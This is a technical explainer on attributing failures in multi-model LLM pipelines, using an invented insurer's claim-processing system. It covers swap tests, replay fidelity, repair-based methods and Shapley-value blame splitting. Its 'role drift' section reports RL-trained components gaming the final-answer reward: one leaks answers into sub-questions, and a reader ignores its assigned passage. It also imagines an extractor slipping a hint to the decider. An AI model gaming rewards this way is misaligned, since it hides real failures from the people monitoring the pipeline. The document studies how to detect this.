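The last of these is the closest to a swap test, but it also replaces the model at every later step. If the insurer applied it at the extractor, it would replace the summariser and decider too. To change only one component, the insurer would have to switch back to the June models at the next step.

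Shah uses the first intervention to find the cause of a failure, but redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. The table shows this problem for two wrongly approved claims. In one, the summary mentioned the exclusion but the decider overlooked it. In the other, the extractor omitted the exclusion clause. On a redraw, the extractor omits the clause 20% of the time, and the summariser passes on whatever it receives.

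| Step redrawn, along with all later steps | Wrong approvals if the decider had overlooked the exclusion | Wrong approvals if the extractor had omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 26% | 26% |
| Summariser | 10% | 90% |
| Decider | 10% | 90% |

For the first claim, redrawing any of the three steps usually prevents the wrong approval, although only the decider made a mistake. Redrawing the extractor helps because the decider then runs again. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the last point where a new decision could have prevented the error. The rule correctly selects the decider for the first claim, and should select the extractor for the second.

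However, for the second claim, the component that the rule selects depends on the number of runs. Redrawing the decider still prevents one wrong approval in ten. If 2 of 20 runs end correctly, a bootstrap interval for this effect includes zero, and the rule selects the extractor. If 5 of 50 do, the interval excludes zero, and the rule selects the decider. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 20 percentage points, would keep the selection from changing as runs are added.

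Consistent errors are a more serious problem in a search for drift. If the June extractor omits the clause from this claim every time, redrawing its output changes nothing, and the extractor appears as harmless as the summariser. The insurer would have to restore the March version or force the correct output to discover the extractor's effect.

Shah tested the method only on synthetic cases with a known cause. In a three-step example, it found the decisive middle step. In another, two steps jointly caused the failure, and the method used Shapley values to divide the blame almost equally between them. These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not how often the method finds the right step in a real agent.

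### Replacing a step with a correction

Other methods replace a suspicious step with a better one. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write up to three small corrections for each step of a failed run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits an orchestrator's plan or the instructions the orchestrator gives other agents. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a likely faulty step, tests the diagnosis with a matching repair, and uses the result to refine its choice of step. The paper reports the highest accuracy on four benchmarks among methods that use the same diagnosing model.

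| Method | What it replaces or adds | What happens to the later steps | Evidence that the step was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow | the content of any step | executed if a program can run them, otherwise a model predicts the outcome | at least one of three corrections succeeds |
| DoVer | the orchestrator's plan or instructions | executed three times from a saved checkpoint | at least two of three runs succeed |
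| REFLECT | a repair message in the recorded conversation | executed by the agent | failure turns into success |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, but this figure combines executed and predicted outcomes. It executed the corrected programs in a coding benchmark and relied on predicted outcomes for two web-search benchmarks. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of its mathematics benchmark.) When Bonagiri and colleagues manually checked 30 repairs from each search benchmark, 91% and 86% were correct. The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. On the harder search benchmark, removing the answer lowered the result by 21 percentage points.

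DoVer actually runs the repaired system, but the results are often inconclusive. It divides each failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and tests one suspected error per attempt. Of 99 attempts at web-based tasks from Who&When, 16% succeeded in at least two of three runs after the edit. In 21%, the agents carried out the edit but made no progress, which counts against the suspected error. In another 5%, they made some progress. The remaining 58% were inconclusive, often because an agent could not follow the new instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three of the previously inconclusive cases.

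Random variation can make a repair look successful. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if rerun. With a useless correction, it would still succeed at least once in three independent tries 66% of the time, and at least twice 22% of the time. The insurer should therefore compare repaired runs with runs restarted from the same point without a repair. REFLECT comes closer to this comparison. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it also tests placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, although it runs these tests at a temperature of 0.2 and the actual repairs at 0.

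*Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when it continues from a given point in a recorded run with how often it fails from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, and 5 were on tasks that the agent tended to fail from the start. The other 7 were unstable, so the method could not identify a reliable turning point for them.

A successful repair is not evidence of drift, since correcting the decider would also have fixed many claims in March. To adapt these methods, the insurer could take a random sample of claims and insert the March version's output instead of an ideal one.

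### Whether a replay matches the original run

All of these methods assume that the program can return to an earlier point in a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference between two runs had to come from the environment. They saved a snapshot at each of 24 points, restored five byte-identical copies of each one, and let the copies continue.

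The copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The tool failures depended on "random" numbers that the computer took from a fixed sequence, and the snapshot did not include the original run's position in that sequence. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they had the same tool failures, which differed from the original run's. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the original run.

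The final grades were identical throughout because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. Someone who compared only final outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment did not include a real model, so it is unknown whether such differences change the behaviour of an agent that uses one.

In a second environment, the program at first kept using a copy in memory instead of the restored database, and it gave no error message. The researchers noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. The insurer could have the same problem with a cache of old summaries.

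A model behind an API is harder to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that setting a seed may not make a hosted model repeatable. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, does not guarantee exact replay for hosted models and treats re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

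Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something earlier in a run should publish a replay certificate. This is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run, with no edits in either. The researcher has to set the required rate in advance and show that the check can detect real differences. Comparing restored copies with one another is not enough. The kind of agreement depends on the claim:

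- If the claim concerns the exact course of one run, the restored run has to match the reference step by step.
- If the claim concerns an average, such as an error rate, repeated runs have to give the same average within a set margin.

With hosted models, the insurer will usually have to settle for the second kind. It could replay June's claims through the unchanged June pipeline and check that the error rate is still about 26%. To show that the two rates differ by less than five percentage points, it would need about 1,300 claims in each group, far more than the swap test itself needs, though fewer would be enough if it used the same claims in both. The certificate is still a proposal, and neither the experiment with snapshots nor any of the re-running methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed meets its requirements.

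A swap test can still be useful when the replay is imperfect. Both groups run in the same restored environment, so the difference between them can be correct for that environment. The insurer needs to compare the replay with the original runs before concluding that the same difference explains what happened to real customers in June.

### Combinations that never ran in production

A pipeline with the March extractor and the June summariser may never have existed before the test. If the two do not work well together, the swap creates an effect that was not part of the original drift.

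*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* measured how large such effects can be by pairing nine models in every possible way and switching before the last turn of a conversation. It tested each combination on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Of the 72 switches between different models, 16 changed the score significantly on questions about a passage of text, and 18 did so on a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns. Chance alone would produce three or four significant changes on each benchmark.

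In the test of instructions, GPT-5-nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns than when it had written them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about 8 points less often when GPT-5-nano had written them. In the other benchmark, the last model sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier model's answers instead of checking them against the source passage, even though the passage was still in the conversation.

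These figures do not apply directly to the insurer, whose summariser always reads another model's text. Two versions of the same model may also be more compatible than two unrelated ones. Still, effects of this size would hide a true difference of two points. Suppose the insurer edited the summariser's prompt in May to expect "Clause 6.2", while the March extractor writes "6.2". The June summariser might skip these entries, so restoring the March extractor would produce more wrong approvals even though it is the better extractor.

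The insurer can check for this by also putting the June extractor into an otherwise unchanged March pipeline. If only the extractor has changed, the two tests should give about the same difference. If the differences don't match, the extractor's effect depends on the versions around it, and a single swap can't show how much of the drift each part caused.

For conversations that continue across an update, the study recommends recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first turns after the switch. It also suggests running stored conversation histories through a new model before release. An insurer could do the same with stored extracts before it updates the summariser.

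### Tools with side effects

A real insurer's decider might send a letter or start a payment after approving a claim, so re-running 170 claims with two versions of the extractor could send hundreds of unwanted letters. Recorded results can prevent repeated side effects from the steps before the swap. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores these earlier model and tool results from a log, but every tool after the restored point runs live. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, for tools that can do damage.

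Tools that only read data can also distort the test. By the time of the replay, the claims database contains the original claim, so the decider might treat it as an earlier claim for the same flooded kitchen and flag the replayed one as possible fraud. The insurer should use the database as it was on the day of the original request. If a tool can change a test database, the insurer has to reset that database before each run.

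Stored tool results are not always sufficient, because a different version may make calls that have no recorded answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting a rule for such calls in advance. The insurer could send them to a copy of the old database, or count the run as unresolved. It should not drop these runs, because the remaining ones would be those in which the two versions behaved most alike.

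Recording software may also replay less than its users expect. *NovaFabric* has five replay modes, and three only inspect the record. A fourth runs the original command again with the recorded model and tool results. Only the fifth, which is experimental, lets users make changes. A changed model answer reaches the re-run program, but a changed tool result appears only in the new record and cannot affect what the program does.

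### What the tests cost

The insurer can use one control group for all three components. For each claim, the control group needs three model calls, the extractor's test three more, the summariser's two and the decider's one. For 170 claims, this comes to 1,530 calls, plus 680 for the judge. For 5,000 claims, it would come to 45,000 calls, plus 20,000 for the judge.

Before any full swap test, the insurer can run just the March and June extractors on the same several hundred claims, which takes less computation. If both return the same clauses, the insurer can leave the extractor's full swap test until last. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the documentation for a tool called AgentLens, describes four levels of re-running, from repeating a single model call without tools to resuming a whole session with tools.

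*QUIVER* (2026) turns this idea into a rule. After changing a component, engineers measure how much its outputs have changed on a fixed set of inputs. They retest a downstream component only if the change exceeds a limit based on the downstream component's measured sensitivity. This saves calls, but its reliability depends on how change is measured. If the insurer used embedding similarity, the change caused by a missing exclusion could easily stay below the limit.

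The insurer could also run the comparison on new claims. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a platform that routes every model call separately, so a team can test two versions of one component while the others stay the same. The paper reports that this shortened experiments from weeks to hours. Using new claims avoids having to restore an earlier state, and each claim needs only one run. But half of the customers would get decisions from the version that may be worse, and the results would come too late to explain claims that the insurer has already paid.

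## Dividing the blame when several models changed

When two components have changed, the effect of swapping one can depend on which version of the other is running, so the results of two separate swap tests may add up to more or less than the total rise.

### Two updates, one rise in errors

In a second invented incident, the extractor's provider releases a version that lists exclusion clauses last instead of in the order they appear in the policy. The insurer also adds a length limit to the summariser's prompt, so the new summariser tends to leave out the last items on a long list. The decider and the mix of claims stay the same. The insurer runs the same claims through all four combinations of the old and new extractor and summariser.

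| Extractor | Summariser | Summaries that omit the exclusion | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 5% | 14% |
| new | old | 7.5% | 16% |
| old | new | 8.75% | 17% |
| new | new | 20% | 26% |

The new extractor alone adds 2 points and the new summariser alone adds 3, so the two together would give 19% if they did not interact. The remaining 7 of the 12 points arise only when both new versions run together (26 − 16 − 17 + 14 = 7).

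In the new pipeline, restoring the old extractor lowers the rate from 26% to 17%, and restoring the old summariser instead lowers it to 16%. These drops of 9 and 10 points are both correct, but the insurer can't recover all 19 points by restoring both models, because that total counts the 7 joint points twice.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could have changed. The extractor adds 2 points if it changes first and 9 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. The summariser adds 3 if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, so its value is 6.5.

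| How the insurer counts | Extractor | Summariser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each new version alone to the old pipeline | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Restore each old version alone in the new pipeline | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Change the extractor first, then the summariser | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Change the summariser first, then the extractor | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 6.5 | 12 |

With two components, the Shapley value splits the joint points equally. This is a convention for dividing up the total, and it doesn't predict the effect of a repair. Restoring the old extractor would prevent 9 wrong approvals per 100 claims, although the extractor's Shapley share is 5.5.

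### Attributing a change to mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, developed a general method of this kind. It starts from a causal graph and splits the joint distribution of all variables into one mechanism per variable:

P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = Π P(x<sub>j</sub> | parents of x<sub>j</sub>)

For the insurer, this is P(claim) × P(clauses | claim) × P(summary | clauses) × P(decision | summary). The method then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, subset by subset. If T is the set of mechanisms that have changed, the resulting distribution is

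P<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = Π<sub>j in T</sub> P<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> | parents) × Π<sub>j not in T</sub> P<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> | parents)

Let v(T) be the quantity to explain, such as the rate of wrong approvals under P<sub>T</sub>. The Shapley value of mechanism j is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>T</sub> [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and j) − v(T) ]

summed over all sets T that do not include j. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the mechanisms in T change before j.

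Budhathoki and colleagues chose this rule because it is the only one with four properties:

- The values add up to the total change.
- Two mechanisms with the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- A mechanism that has no effect in any combination gets zero.
- If the quantity is a sum of two others, such as wrong approvals for floods and for fires, its values are the sums of theirs.

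A value can also be negative, if an update partly offset the damage from the others.

The method assumes that the graph is correct, has no cycles, stays the same and includes every cause shared by several variables. It also assumes that each mechanism can change without the others. This assumption fails if the extractor and the summariser use the same model endpoint, because one update would change both. The insurer should then treat them as one component. The incoming claims count as a mechanism too, so a change in the mix of policies gets its own share of the blame. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) similarly separates changes in a system's inputs from changes in how its variables respond to their causes.

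Attributing a change in the joint distribution of all variables is simpler. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits exactly into one term per mechanism, so averaging over orders is unnecessary. But it measures how much the text changed, not how much harm the change did. If the new extractor writes "Clause 6.2" and the old one never would have, the divergence is infinite even if every decision stays the same.

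Mechanisms estimated from two samples will differ slightly by chance even if nothing changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable depends on the period once its parents are known, much as CIRCA and RCD do. If the test finds no change for a variable, they assign its mechanism a value of zero.

They checked the estimates on simulated data in which a target was the sum of up to four independent inputs and some noise, so they knew the true contributions. Linear regression, which matched how they generated the data, gave estimates close to the true values. With 500 observations and shifts of 1 to 5, the errors for all variables together averaged 0.29. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, were less accurate, especially for large shifts.

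They also applied the method to 1994 US census data to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. The method attributed almost the entire difference to P(occupation | education), the distribution of occupations among people with the same education. It attributed almost nothing to differences in education, or to differences in income among people with the same occupation and education.

### Estimating combinations that never ran

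Ordinary logs cover few of the combinations the formula needs. With three models and the mix of claims, each either old or new, there are 16 combinations, and the logs from March and June contain two of them, all old and all new. If the models were updated on different dates, logs from the weeks in between would add one or two more. An analyst has to estimate the rest.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to attribute a single model's drop in performance in a new setting to changes in the data. To do this, it reweights the old data. Each old case's weight is the probability of its data under the new mechanisms divided by the probability under the old ones.

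In the insurer's original incident, the extractor missed 5% of exclusions in March and 20% in June. To estimate how March's decider would have performed with June's extractor, the insurer gives each March claim with a missing clause a weight of 20/5 = 4, and each other claim a weight of 80/95 ≈ 0.84. Out of 1,000 March claims, the decider wrongly approved 45 with the clause missing and 95 with it present. The weighted total is 45 × 4 + 95 × 0.84 ≈ 260, which gives an estimated wrong-approval rate of 26%.

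For more complicated data, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its predicted probabilities. They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from Midwestern hospitals, after removing some of the older patients, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 30% of the increase in error to the difference in age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 37%. This supports the attribution, although the researchers had created part of the age difference themselves.

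Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine reweighting with regression, so that an error in one can be corrected by the other. With a single upstream variable X and an outcome Y, their estimate is

E<sub>new</sub>[g(X)] + E<sub>old</sub>[a(X) × (Y − g(X))]

where g(X) predicts the outcome under the old mechanism and a(X) is the weight. Suppose the insurer's regression wrongly predicts that March's decider approves 50% of claims with a missing clause, when the true figure is 90%. The first term is then 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 50% = 18%. The second term adds the weighted prediction error, 0.20 × (90% − 50%) = 8%, which gives the correct 26%. If the weights are wrong but the regression is right, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is again correct.

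The method uses one regression and one set of weights for each mechanism, and only one of the two has to be right. It also provides confidence intervals. In 1,000 simulated datasets, the combined estimate was about as accurate as the correct method when either the regressions or the weights were wrong. When both were wrong, its error was significantly larger than with correct models.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also analysed the pay gap between men and women, using the same causal graph as Budhathoki and colleagues but data from 2015. They attributed most of the $7.91 hourly gap to differences in pay within the same education and occupation. In the earlier analysis, this part was close to zero. The two datasets are 21 years apart and measure income differently, so the results do not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat such a breakdown as a fixed fact about the system.

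Text makes these estimates much harder. Reweighting requires that everything in the new data could also have occurred in the old data. If the June extractor writes "Clause 6.2" where the March version wrote "6.2", the March data contain no example of how the March summariser would have handled the new format. Reducing each text to a few variables would avoid this gap but bring back the problem of lossy summaries. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) acknowledges that building the classifiers can be difficult even with images.

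### Does the order of the changes matter?

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object to averaging over all orders. Their paper, which shares two authors with the 2021 one, deals with business metrics such as revenue, the product of units sold and average price. Since the price influences how many units customers buy, they argue that the price has to change first, and that Shapley values average over "impossible orders". They calculate the contribution of units sold as the average of

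[n<sub>new</sub> − f<sub>old</sub>(p<sub>new</sub>)] × p<sub>new</sub>

where n is the number of units, p is the price, and f<sub>old</sub> predicts sales at a given price from the old data. The price gets the rest of the change, including its indirect effect through sales.

This approach needs a causal model only for the few links that analysts add to an ordinary breakdown of the metrics. In a system with over 130 metrics, it ran in 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the 2021 method. Zhou and colleagues also found that the 2021 method gave unstable results with about 30 daily observations per period.

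They ran simulations in which either the price alone or both price and sales changed. When only the price changed, their method and the Shapley method both gave results close to the true contributions, while a breakdown that ignored the link between price and sales wrongly assigned blame to sales. When both changed, their method came closest. But the simulations define the true contributions by the same causal order that the method assumes, so they can't be used to test whether that order is the right way to divide a joint effect.

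If the insurer divided the blame in the order that information flows through the pipeline, it would assign 2 points to the extractor and 10 to the summariser. The extractor runs before the summariser on every claim, but either could have been updated first. To explain the history of its error rate, the insurer can use the actual update dates. If the summariser changed in April and the extractor in May, the rate rose by 3 points and then by 9. But this method assigns all 7 joint points to the later update. The Shapley value is more suitable when the dates are unknown or when the insurer does not want the split to depend on them.

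### Running every combination

The insurer can often run a pipeline with any combination of old and new models, which isn't possible with a labour market. If the old versions are still available, it can measure each v(T) with the swap tests already described, without a regression, weights or a numerical summary of the text.

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for the four modules of an agent, which handled planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module used either a weak default model, Llama3-8B, or a stronger test model, which gave 16 combinations. On algebra problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test model, replacing only the planner changed the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, a drop that could easily be chance with 250 problems. Replacing the action module as well raised the rate to 63.2%, and then replacing the reasoning module raised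 it to 78.0%. Across all the mathematics tasks, the Shapley values were 44 points for action, 13 for reasoning and 4 each for planning and reflection.

Yang and colleagues also built agents by choosing, for each module, the model with the highest Shapley value. On shopping tasks, the agent scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics, it solved 83.8% of problems, fewer than the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B solved when it ran all four modules. Shapley values describe the combinations in the experiment and may not predict how well parts from different experiments work together. They also depend on the default model, and the March versions are a natural default for studying drift.

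*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) provides software for such experiments. In the paper's test, a question-answering pipeline had three retrieval options, three models and a dummy step that changed nothing. Each of the 18 combinations answered 50 questions, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. Going from no retrieval to the best retrieval raised the weakest model's mean score by 1.23 points, but the strongest model's by only 0.65, so a swap test with just one of these models would have been misleading about the other. The analysis correctly found no effect for the dummy step, although the software's output included a warning that the p-values might be unstable.

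Estimating interactions requires large samples. If the insurer runs 170 separate claims through each of the four combinations, the estimate of 7 joint points has a 95% margin of error of about 11.5 points either way, and each Shapley value has a margin of almost 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, the insurer needs about 940 claims per combination. Establishing that the summariser's share is larger than the extractor's would take about 21,600 per combination, because the insurer would have to distinguish 17% from 16%. Using the same claims in every combination reduces the number needed, but the insurer should still give little weight to the difference between 5.5 and 6.5.

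### When there are too many combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each additional component, so three components have 8, four have 16, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. The number grows faster if a component has more than two versions.

The insurer can first leave out components whose answers to the reference inputs haven't changed. It can also reuse intermediate texts, as in the single swap tests. For three models with two versions each, running every combination from the start takes 24 model calls per claim. If the insurer saves each extractor's output for both summarisers, and each summary for both deciders, it needs only 14 calls (2 + 4 + 8).

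For longer lists, the usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. The insurer starts from the old pipeline, updates one component at a time in a random order, and records how much each update changes the error rate. It repeats this with other orders and averages the results for each component. With 20 components and 50 random orders, this takes at most 952 combinations instead of over a million, but it introduces some sampling error. Zhang and colleagues and Quintas-Martinez and colleagues both mention approximations for cases where the exact calculation would take too long.

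Another shortcut, which Lukassen and colleagues plan to add to their software, is a fractional design. It tests a carefully chosen part of the combinations, but can confuse one component's effect with an interaction between others. Suppose the decider also has a new version, which behaves exactly like the old one. The insurer tests only four of the eight combinations:

| Combination | Wrong approvals |
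|---|---|
| Only the decider is new | 14% |
| Only the extractor is new | 16% |
| Only the summariser is new | 17% |
| All three are new | 26% |

Each component is new in two of the four combinations, so the design looks balanced. The average is 20% with the new decider and 16.5% with the old one, but the decider's apparent 3.5-point effect comes entirely from the interaction between the extractor and the summariser. A fractional design helps identify components that may be responsible, but the insurer should run the missing combinations before blaming one of them.

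Averages can also hide opposing effects. If a new extractor lowers the error rate by 4 points with the old summariser and raises it by 4 with the new one, its Shapley value is zero. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) found this pattern in a system of interchangeable skill modules, where the gains and losses from swaps involving one dominant module cancelled out on average. The insurer should therefore keep the full table of combinations next to the Shapley values.

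### When a better component makes the pipeline worse

A component can improve at its own job and still cause more errors at the end of the pipeline. Suppose a new extractor misses 2% of exclusions instead of 5%, but returns the full wording of every clause. The old summariser, which had rarely received such long texts, now drops the exclusion in 10% of the claims where the extractor found it. In total, 2% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.8% of summaries omit the exclusion, and wrong approvals rise from 14% to about 19%.

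*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) named and defined this problem, which the 2016 study of image captioning had already observed. In a self-defeating improvement, an upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse, even after engineers have retrained the downstream model on the new inputs. The definition excludes milder incompatibilities that retraining would fix. Few teams retrain a rented language model after every upstream update, so those incompatibilities could also affect a pipeline like the insurer's.

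To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the avoidable error of a downstream model w with upstream model v into three parts:

L(w, v) − L* = [L(w<sub>best</sub>, v) − L*] + [L(w<sub>class</sub>, v) − L(w<sub>best</sub>, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w<sub>class</sub>, v)]

L is the downstream error and L* is the lowest error any system could achieve. The model w<sub>best</sub> is the best possible downstream model for v's outputs, and w<sub>class</sub> is the best one of the type the engineers use.

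- **Upstream error** is what even the best downstream model would get wrong, because v's output lacks something it needs. It can rise if v's own test rewards the wrong things, for example if it counts a missed exclusion no more heavily than a missed definition.
- **Approximation error** arises because the chosen type of downstream model is too simple to use v's output well.
- **Estimation error** arises because training on limited data did not find the best model of that type.

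If two upstream models feed the same downstream model, their errors may offset each other. Correcting one model can then expose the other's errors.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. An upstream model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the two images, and the system uses this to calculate distances. Training this model with a different objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector on the new output. The table shows the detectors' average precision, where higher is better.

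| Detector | Cars, before | Cars, after | Pedestrians, before | Pedestrians, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new upstream model was better within 20 metres and worse beyond. Most cars were farther away than that, so its output became less useful for detecting them, which is probably a rise in upstream error. The fall in Point-RCNN's pedestrian score needs a different explanation, because the evaluation counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the upstream model had improved. The training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. Once the researchers removed these from the training data, the pedestrian detectors could benefit from the upstream improvement, and the new upstream model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1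 to 46.1.

### When a component stops doing its own job

Conversely, the final answers can improve while a component stops doing its assigned task. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this "role drift" in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*. They trained pipelines with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, regardless of which model had done the work.

In one pipeline, a 7-billion-parameter model split each question into simpler ones for a much weaker model to answer. Accuracy rose from 24% to 55%, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, so the weaker model often only had to copy it. In the other pipeline, a reader model answered yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Its accuracy also rose, but it increasingly relied on its own memory. When the researchers replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite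 answer, the reader followed the new passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% expected from a reader that ignores the passage.

Cao and colleagues then added a penalty, called Role Anchor, to keep each model in its role. For every possible next token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the instructions that describe the role:

u(token) = log P(token | role instructions) − log P(token | neutral instructions)

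Training may change the predictions, but the penalty grows if the instructions no longer shift them as they did at the start. With the penalty, the share of sub-questions that contained the answer stayed at about 14%, and on average 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Most of the apparent learning had come from the shortcut. The exact share is uncertain, because the penalty may also prevent some legitimate learning, and accuracy was somewhat higher with the strongest penalty tested. For the reader, the penalty reduced accuracy much less, to 38% instead of 45%.

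Role drift also counts as drift here, but a team that monitors only the final error rate will see an improvement, and a Shapley value calculated from accuracy will credit the component that left its role. The harm may appear much later, if someone updates the documents. The reader may then keep giving outdated answers from memory, and the update will look like the cause because it's the most recent change. To detect role drift earlier, the team has to test each component's own job, for example by swapping the passage as Cao and colleagues did.

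Role Anchor needs access to the model's weights and token probabilities, so the insurer could not use it on rented models. The experiments also covered only two pipelines with small models. Still, the risk applies to anyone who trains several components together on the final outcome. An extractor that learned to add "probably not covered" to its list of clauses would make the decider look more accurate, until the insurer replaced the decider with one that ignored the remark.

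### What changed, what failed and what to repair

In the example of the more thorough extractor, the answer to "which component is to blame?" depends on what the insurer wants to do.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which component changed? | the extractor | restoring its old version lowers wrong approvals from 19% to 14% |
| Which component cannot cope with the change? | the summariser | it drops exclusions that are present in its input |
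| Which repair is cheapest? | possibly a short program between the two that puts exclusions first | the cost of each repair, and the error rate when the insurer re-runs the claims with it |

A Shapley value measures how much each model's change contributed to the rise in failures. It assigns the whole rise to the extractor and none to the summariser, which has only one version. A judge that reads the summaries without the exclusion would mostly blame the summariser, because in about five out of six of them the extractor had returned the clause and the summariser dropped it. These findings are compatible, and the insurer needs both to choose a repair.

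Keeping a change and fixing another model is sometimes better than undoing the change. Restoring the old extractor would bring wrong approvals back to 14%. If the insurer keeps the new one and stops the summariser from dropping exclusions, the summaries will lack only the 2% of exclusions that the extractor misses, and wrong approvals will fall to 11.6%, below the rate in March.
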